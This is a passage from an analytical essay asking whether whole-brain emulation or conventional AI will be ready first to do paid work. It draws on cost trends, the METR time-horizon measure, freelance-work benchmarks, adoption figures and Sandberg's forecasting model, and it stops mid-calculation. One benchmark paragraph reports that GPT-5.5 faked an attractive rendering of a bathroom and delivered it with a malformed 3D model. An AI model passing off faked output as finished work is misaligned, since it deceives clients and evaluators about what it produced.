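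They began by disabling one transistor at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that some games use and others don't, so it would be careless to conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

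Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence which others got some links right but missed an obvious one. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of the whole chip to six underlying signals, they recovered its clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real features but reveal little about how the chip processes information.

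Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience's methods may fail to explain the brain no matter how much data researchers collect. Their test was narrow, because it covered only the games' start-up and used textbook methods, and newer methods may improve on some of these. A chip also differs from a brain in many ways, though most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand.

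The simulation is the most important part of the study for emulation. Enthusiasts had made it by photographing the chip through a microscope and tracing its wiring, much as a connectomics team would, and it runs the original games. Copying therefore worked even though analysis failed, which supports Hanson's comparison of emulation to porting a program. But the enthusiasts already knew how a transistor turns inputs into outputs, and the chip has just one type of transistor. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and biologists don't know how most of them turn inputs into outputs.

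The study also shows that the premise about computing is too simple. Jonas and Kording pointed out that complex artificial neural networks were as opaque as brains, and nobody designed their inner workings layer by layer. AI developers have made progress without understanding these networks because they can retrain, copy and retest them. Their advantage over biologists now comes more from speed and control than from knowing how the finished system works.

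### Which measurements get cheaper fastest?

Molecular biology has one of the steepest cost declines of any technology. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of reading DNA since 2001. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, gives about $95 million per human genome in 2001 and $500 in 2022. The cost fell 190,000-fold, halving about every 14 months. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, computing would have improved about 1,300-fold over the same period.

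The table converts several trends into the time each takes to double in performance or halve in price.

| Measure | Change | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---:|
| Price of a given AI test score | 13 times cheaper each year | 3 months |
| Cost of reading a human genome, 2001–2022 | 190,000 times cheaper | 14 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | Up 49% a year | 1.7 years |
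| Performance per dollar of graphics chips, longer trend | Up about 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| Data rate of recordings from neurons, since 2008 | Up about 100-fold | 2.6 years |
| Cost per neuron of a connectome, worm to recent fly and zebrafish projects | 165 times cheaper in about 40 years | 5.4 years |
| New drugs per dollar of research, 1950–2010 | Falling | Halved every 9 years |

The chip figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. Its estimate for recent growth has a 90% range of 36% to 66% a year. The estimate uses the speeds on chips' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. The figure for AI test scores comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) and combines the effects of cheaper chips, better software and competition between sellers. The price of a given score falls fastest just after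 a model first reaches it, and two years later it is falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of sequencing had fallen faster than the cost of computing.

Sequencing costs fell most sharply in 2008, from around $3 million per genome in January to $750,000 in October, as the institute's sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Costs have probably kept falling since 2022. In October 2026 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade "enabling the $60 genome", although a vendor's price may not include the labour, equipment and overheads that NHGRI counts. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) reports that an earlier Ultima machine could read more than 30,000 genomes a year and needed only about an hour of human work to start each run.

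This record is evidence against the view that biological measurement must improve slowly, but DNA was an unusually favourable target. It is a sequence of four letters, nearly every cell in the body carries the same sequence, and chemists can copy it before reading it. There is only one copy of each synapse, and its strength depends on many molecules that a single test can't capture. Even for DNA, reading has advanced much further than writing. The same 2025 update found neither new instruments for making DNA nor performance figures for such instruments released since 2008.

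Progress in recording from neurons is a better guide to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings now capture about 100 times as much data per second as in 2008, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is sampled. That is about as fast as the long-run improvement in graphics chips, but the starting point was very low. The largest mouse recordings sample a million neurons twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain a thousand times a second, enough to catch individual spikes, would require 35,000 times as much data. At the present rate, that would take until the 2060s, even if it became possible to record from deep in the brain.

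The drug figure comes from a 2012 analysis by Jack Scannell and colleagues, who called the trend "Eroom's law", or Moore's law backwards. The trend shows that cheaper measurement can do little for the final product. Drug development is also a hard test of progress in biology, because a new drug has to improve on existing ones and satisfy increasingly cautious regulators. Builders of an emulation wouldn't face those obstacles, but they would share the drug industry's main technical difficulty of predicting how changing a few molecules will affect a whole living system.

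### How much of the gap is money?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that probably no more than 5,000 people work on emulation, even counting overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. The 500 or fewer who work on it directly would cost at most $100 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. Buyers spent nearly 2,000 times as much on AI chips alone in 2025, about $196 billion according to Epoch AI. At that rate, they spent $150 million in under seven hours, as much as BRAIN CONNECTS, the American programme for mapping the mouse brain, promised over five years.

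Much of AI's progress has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper and better-used chips therefore account for a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Comparing the two fields' results without comparing their budgets makes biologists look less capable than they are.

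More money would help with scanning, which mainly needs more microscopes, and with the worm, where a few years of well-planned experiments could supply much of the missing data. It would help less where researchers don't yet know what to measure. The Human Brain Project received about €600 million, rather than the €1 billion first announced, and produced no emulation. Money can also pay for more neurons to mature at once, but it can't make a neuron mature in a day.

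The funding gap also partly results from the technical gap. Investors put money into AI because each improved model can be sold within months. Sequencing attracted money for a similar reason, since hospitals and laboratories wanted every cheaper machine. An emulation project has few customers before it is finished. If a government or a very rich donor spent $10 billion a year on emulation anyway, it would probably advance much faster than its history suggests, but the slowest experiments would still limit its pace.

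### What AlphaFold solved

AI could narrow the gap by doing some of the biologists' work. The strongest evidence is protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on a particular shape. Lee had used it in 2011 as an example of computers' limits, writing that even the most powerful ones were unlikely to predict the shape from an arbitrary chain "within our lifetimes", because the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

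Commenters under the post quickly pointed out that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and that the proteins in living things may be much easier. One added that protein folding in nature doesn't solve the worst cases either. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. The company later published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

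AlphaFold 2 takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts the positions of the atoms in the folded protein. It doesn't follow the folding or show how the protein moves afterwards. An ion channel works by changing shape. A predicted structure may show the pore, but a modeller also needs to know how quickly it opens when the voltage changes and how many such channels the neuron has.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit with one another and with DNA, drugs and other molecules. This is a substantial advance on protein interactions, which Lee considered an even harder problem. But the predicted structure of two joined molecules doesn't show how often they meet in a cell or what happens next. Structure predictors don't track the thousands of kinds of protein that interact in every neuron, in amounts that change with experience.

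AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory work. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had measured and deposited in a public archive since the 1970s. Nobody has a comparable archive of synapses measured before and after learning. AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper where large sets of examples exist, such as the corrections people have made to traced neurons.

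### Virtual cells and the queue for the laboratory

Several groups are trying to extend this success to whole cells with virtual cell models, which are programs that predict how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or a switched-off gene. Most current versions predict which genes become more or less active. In *Nature Methods* in 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested five large models of this type and two other deep-learning programs against very simple formulas. One formula, for instance, predicted the effect of altering two genes together by adding up the effects of altering each alone. None of the seven programs beat the simple formulas.

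That result may not hold for newer models with more data, but it gives reason to doubt that AI will soon fill in the missing biology of neurons. The programs had to predict a single type of response, mostly in cells that grow easily in a dish. Building an emulator requires predicting how a neuron's electrical behaviour and synapses change over time, and there are far fewer examples to train on.

AI has been more useful for deciding what to try. In a 2025 study, James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues had a team of AI agents design 92 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against the virus that causes covid. The researchers then made and tested them, and two bound better to recent variants of the virus while still binding well to the original. The agents designed the nanobodies quickly, but the researchers could identify those two only through laboratory tests.

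Surveys suggest that this is becoming common. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. But the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for about a quarter. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

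Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. Among respondents who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, whereas biologists have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

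AI companies' records of how scientists use their products give little sign that AI has removed the wait for experiments. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions. Its main finding, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), was that scientists use AI most where it already works well, not on the problems they consider hardest. These records can't show how much AI contributes through robots or specialised biological models, and the companies have an interest in the results.

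A simple formula shows why the wait matters. If AI makes a share p of a project's work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Suppose one round of an experiment on learning rules takes twelve weeks, of which eight go on growing and testing neurons and four on planning and analysis. If AI does the planning and analysis ten times faster, each round takes 8.4 weeks and the project runs 1.4 times faster. Even with instant planning and analysis, it would run only 1.5 times faster.

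AI could overcome that limit by choosing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer rounds, or by running robots that test more conditions per round. Both would help emulation a great deal. But the same AI systems can also work on improving AI, where most experiments run on computers and don't involve waiting for cells. Unless AI becomes unusually good at laboratory work, it will probably speed up emulation research but speed up AI research more, leaving emulation further behind.

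## Measuring how much paid work AI can already do

No whole-brain emulation does paid work yet, so researchers can measure only conventional AI. They test it on invented tasks and on jobs that clients once commissioned, and they survey the firms and workers who use it. These methods produce very different results, mostly because they measure different things.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

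An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The human time indicates how hard the task is, not how long the AI spends on it. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

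METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In one form, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

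where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through both points has β = 1 and h = 2 hours. It gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% at half an hour, 1/(1 + 1) = 50% at two hours and 1/(1 + 4) = 20% at eight hours. On this curve, the model would fail one in 13 ten-minute tasks and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less.

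The curve also doesn't show how widely success rates vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

The longest AI time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If that continued for another 22 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year.

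METR needed the new tasks because models were becoming too capable for the old ones to measure well. The set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%.

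The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of up to that size, a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

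Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive and the recent part more so.

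A horizon of a day or more doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anybody's job, because METR's tasks come mostly from three technical fields, and each task has full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed also knew no more about the project than a new recruit would, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

### Work without a clear right answer

METR's latest tests include some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower starting point.

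AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it released success rates, which are summarised in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Its agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. They completed slightly under half (46%) of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so their time horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

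Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at a stricter standard of 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. One extrapolation of METR's results gave the best models in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at that standard. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and nine minutes. But 26.7 hours is almost certainly too high, because METR's own measurements two months later reached only about that length at 50% success. When Naam compares the companies' models with estimates for those same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. Even so, ordinary research work is clearly much harder for AI than METR's tasks.

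AI can reduce the need for paid labour without finishing any task alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, to help speed up a program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment used only one fairly technical task, but it measured a benefit that tests of AI working alone miss.

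### Jobs that clients paid for

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of desk work. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and selected the five highest-earning, mainly digital occupations in each, with 44 in the final set. According to Epoch AI, the 1,320 tasks require real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. An expert compares the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best AI won or tied about 74% of the comparisons, in results that predate the current leading models.

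AI does far worse on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues assembled. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development, and the typical one takes a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best score rose to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, in less than a year. Fable 5 achieved that score, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

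People judge the work in both benchmarks, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, which is what language models are best at producing. Many freelance projects require an agent to operate professional graphics software and get several connected files right. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were still too crude for a professional job. In another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a malformed 3D model.

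When the Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge in place of the human ones, the AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. To catch the faked bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI is weak at operating that kind of software. Unreliable automated judging is a problem for training too, because the training that has worked so well for code depends on checking huge numbers of attempts automatically.

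Time horizons don't predict AI's success on these projects either, because AI is no less likely to succeed on the ones that take people longest. It can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet it can't reliably transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game. An employer therefore can't use METR's 27-hour figure to work out which freelance jobs AI can do.

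Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on these benchmarks to mean more useful AI, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

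No test has yet shown that AI can do, at an acceptable quality and price, the tasks that account for more than half of desk-work wages. GDPval comes closest, but its 74% is a share of selected tasks rather than of wages, and it leaves out the meetings, questions and corrections that go with each document.

### What an accepted job costs

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per freelance project and the other two models up to $50. If every attempt used its full budget and the client paid for the failures too, each accepted project would cost about $950 with Fable 5 ($150 ÷ 0.158) and $600 with Opus 4.8. The professionals charged $633 on average. Many attempts would cost less than the limit, and a client who knew which projects suited AI could avoid most failures. However, someone would still have to check the work.

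These costs should fall quickly if the drop in AI prices that Roodman and Bye reported in September 2026 continues. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year overall, which would cut the cost of a $950 project to $73 after one year. The trend comes from short test questions, so it may not hold for long projects with many files. The newest models can also still be expensive, as Fable 5 needed a larger budget than its rivals. Even so, price is unlikely to be an obstacle for long once AI can do a task.

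### One model for thousands of tasks

When each new task needed its own narrow system, only common tasks were worth automating. A system that costs $500,000 to build and saves $5 per use has to run 100,000 times to pay for itself. If a firm can instead spend $500 on instructions for a general-purpose model, 100 uses are enough, so much rarer tasks can now be worth automating.

AI is also improving at many tasks at once. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved gradually across most of the tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to small groups of them. AI is therefore taking over work step by step, consistent with the argument's third premise, but mostly by becoming more reliable at thousands of tasks together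 rather than mastering them one by one. The study covers only text tasks that a language model can attempt, so the pattern may not hold for design or repairs.

Specialised software still matters, but a general model now operates it. The agents in the freelance tests had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for work such as 3D modelling, page layout and sound editing. Relying on one model means that a single weakness affects many occupations. For example, an agent that uses graphical software poorly will struggle with both architecture and video editing.

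### Robots

Physical work has changed much less. Most robots still repeat a few movements in factories and warehouses. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only in limited areas. Humanoid robots, which their makers hope will do many kinds of work, have mostly been tried on simple jobs. In late 2025 the American company Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, which is useful work but a single repeated task.

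Developers of language models could start with a large archive of written work, but nobody has a comparable record of how people move and handle objects. Robots also have to practise in real time unless a simulation is good enough, and their mistakes can injure people. An emulation of a plumber might have an advantage here, because the plumber already knew how to work with their hands. But nobody has built a robot body that would give the emulation familiar sensations and respond to its commands.

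### How much firms and workers use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, cites higher overall figures of 42.7% of US firms from the World Bank and 78% from an international survey of executives. The figures probably differ because a count of all businesses includes many very small ones, while executive surveys tend to reach larger companies.

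Many people who use AI at work use it only occasionally. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026). Even so, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached almost 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

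The financial effects are smaller. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Executives in the survey that Orrell cites estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. They reported almost no net effect on employment.

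Some employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports nearly 21,000 cuts in November, the most since May, with layoffs rising in insurance and consumer goods. These counts could be too high, because companies can blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, or too low, because they miss jobs that employers quietly leave unfilled.

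The wider labour market shows no sign of mass replacement of workers by AI. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November, its lowest since January 2025, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. National figures could still miss job losses in particular occupations if the people affected soon find other work.

### Why capability runs ahead of use

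Checking explains part of the gap. Suppose a person takes T minutes to do a task and c minutes to check an AI's attempt. The AI's work is acceptable with probability p, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. With AI, the task takes the person an average of

c + (1 − p) × T

minutes, so AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T. If a one-hour task takes five minutes to check, an AI that succeeds half the time cuts the person's work to 35 minutes. If checking takes half an hour, the same AI saves nothing. Programmers can often check code by running tests, while a lawyer may have to reread the sources behind a legal opinion. AI can therefore be much more useful in software than in law even if its success rate is the same in both.

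Firms also have to change how they work. An AI may draft a set of accounts in minutes, but the accounts won't be finished much sooner if the client takes two weeks to send the receipts. The firm has to give the AI access to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and find other work for the people whose tasks have shrunk. Survey results lag further behind, because a firm's answers in August reflect decisions it made about older models.

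### Most mental work soon, or a widening gap?

Some researchers infer from the trends that AI will be able to do most mental work within a few years. Time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, and the best score on the freelance projects has risen sixfold in less than a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also expect AI to speed up its own development, citing METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the current weaknesses could disappear sooner than past progress suggests.

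In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability.

These views are partly compatible, because slow organisations would delay adoption but not capability. The gap between verifiable and open-ended work limits capability, since much desk work has no automatic test of success. The evidence on that gap is mixed. METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models designed, yet the freelance scores, which depend on human judges, are rising fast from a low base. If those scores stall at around 20% while time horizons keep doubling, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan will look right about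 the gap. If they pass 50% in the next year or two, it will be hard to argue that AI's progress is confined to work a computer can check.

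## Estimating which route finishes first

A microscope's speed or an AI's test score doesn't directly give a finishing date, so a forecaster has to estimate when each part of each route will be ready, allow for error in those estimates, and calculate which route usually finishes first. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made such estimates for emulation but not for conventional AI.

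### An emulation waits for its slowest part

In Sandberg's model, a human emulation needs a fast enough computer, a scanner that can handle a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running program. It arrives when the last of them does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

If the computers are ready in 2045, the scanners in 2038 and the neuroscience in 2061, the emulation arrives in 2061. Nobody knows these dates, so Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times, each time drawing the dates at random from a range of guesses and recording the result.

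The hardware date depends on how much biology the emulation includes. Each run draws a level of detail, usually at or near level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which tracks currents and ion channels in compartments of each neuron. The level of detail determines the required computing speed, C. The run also draws a computer budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Computing speed per dollar, M(t), follows an S-shaped curve based on past data, growing quickly and eventually leveling off. The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. If speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 to 2.5 years, as it has for AI and graphics chips, a project with $1 million waits 17 to 25 years longer than one with $1 billion.

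For the other two dates, Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would begin in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning would then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The neuroscience would start at the same time but have a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg thought it was the hardest part to predict.

Among the runs in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of these runs, before 2053 in a quarter and before 2080 in three quarters. In 20% of all runs, emulation never arrives, because computers stop improving too soon. Hardware is the last part to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

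Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflect the author's own guesses. Using an older set of computing data moves the median only to 2059, but raises the chance of arrival before 2040 to 10% and the share of runs in which emulation never arrives to 51%. The median is therefore less sensitive to the choice of data than the two ends of the forecast. The model also assumes that neuroscientists will eventually learn to turn a scan into a working brain, so the 20% excludes the chance that they never do.

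### What has changed since 2014

The computing data come from a 2006 paper, and the budgets are now small compared with the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025. Assuming the same doubling times, a project with $100 billion for computers could start 11 to 17 years earlier than one with $1 billion.

The start date needs correcting in the other direction. Sandberg meant the year when small exploratory scans give way to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Twelve of the 30 possible starting years have passed, and the largest American programme still aims at a mouse. If every starting year was equally likely, 40% of the runs began too early. Removing them would make the estimated dates for scanning and neuroscience later.

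Hardware also looks less likely to be the last part to be ready. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Updating the model would therefore probably raise neuroscience's share of the delays, but it's unclear whether the median would move earlier or later.

A more basic problem is that Sandberg's model estimates when the first emulation could run, which may be well before emulations are cheap enough to compete for paid work. The model counts an emulation as finished when a project can afford the computers to run one, even if they cost $1 billion. Sandberg thought that emulations would begin to compete with people at about $1 million each. In the 56% of runs where hardware comes last, the first emulation costs more than $1 million. If it costs the full $1 billion, the price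 has to fall a thousandfold, which would take another 17 to 25 years. In the runs where neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap enough for emulations to compete almost at once.

### Newer dates for emulation

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these budgets and dates optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the first human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

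The mouse date already looks hard to meet. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports an estimate that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Most of the 2030s would then pass before anyone had a complete map to build on. For the human emulation that Schons has in mind, researchers would combine data from many brains, so it would be generic and still have to learn a job.

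Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus are less optimistic. In October 2025, their combined estimate for the first full human emulation was November 2073 (*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?*, 2019). On a related question, their central estimate for the cost of an hour of the first emulation's experience was $7,620, far more than an hour of a human accountant's work costs, though their range ran from $138 to $381,000.

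These dates are decades apart, but almost all fall in the second half of the century or just before it. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an entry in a list of questions about AI safety, describes moderate agreement between Sandberg's median and Hanson's guess of within a century. It describes much wider disagreement about when AI will arrive, so most disputes about which comes first stem from different expectations for AI.

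### When forecasters expect AI to finish

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, shortened his forecast for superintelligence in 2026. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

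In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

Both forecasts are about AI that can do more than this comparison requires. A system could do the tasks behind half of desk-work wages, at a lower price than people, well before it beat every expert or automated everything. But the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected full automation later than either forecast. Their answers predate most of the progress that changed Patel's mind, but they show how much informed people can disagree.

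Only a few forecasts directly address which route will finish first. A 2011 figure that appears to give emulation a one-in-four chance needs careful interpretation. It comes from an informal poll at a conference in Oxford, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011). The poll asked how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to a human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose "extremely close to biology", the option that covered emulation. Twelve chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve chose a completely artificial one.

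The 25% is therefore a share of respondents. Someone who circled the artificial option may still have given emulation a 30% chance, and someone who circled emulation may have thought it only slightly more likely to come first. Only about 41% of the participants returned the form, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the answers were statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050. One respondent listed AI mathematicians as good as the best humans among the signs that such machines were less than five years away.

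Metaculus forecasters gave whole-brain emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

### Combining the two sets of dates

The table below uses Sandberg's results to divide the future into periods. The emulation percentages are shares of all runs, including the 20% in which emulation never arrives, so each is four fifths of the corresponding figure for successful runs. The two AI columns are illustrative weights that nobody has proposed as forecasts. In the first, AI has a 50% chance of finishing before 2040, which is close to Erdil's median. The second is nearer to Patel's view.

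| Period | Emulation arrives | AI finishes (slower) | AI finishes (faster) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2040 | 1.9% | 50% | 90% |
| 2040 to 2053 | 18.1% | 20% | 5% |
| 2053 to 2064 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2064 to 2080 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| After 2080 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Never | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose for now that the two dates have nothing to do with each other. Emulation comes first if AI finishes in a later period, and in half the cases where both fall in the same one. If emulation arrives between 2040 and 2053, for example, the slower weights leave a 30% chance that AI finishes later and a 20% chance of a tie. Emulation then wins 30% + 10% = 40% of the time. Doing this for every period gives

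(1.9% × 0.75) + (18.1% × 0.40) + (20% × 0.25) + (20% × 0.15) + (20% × 0.05) ≈ 18%.

With the faster weights, the same sum is

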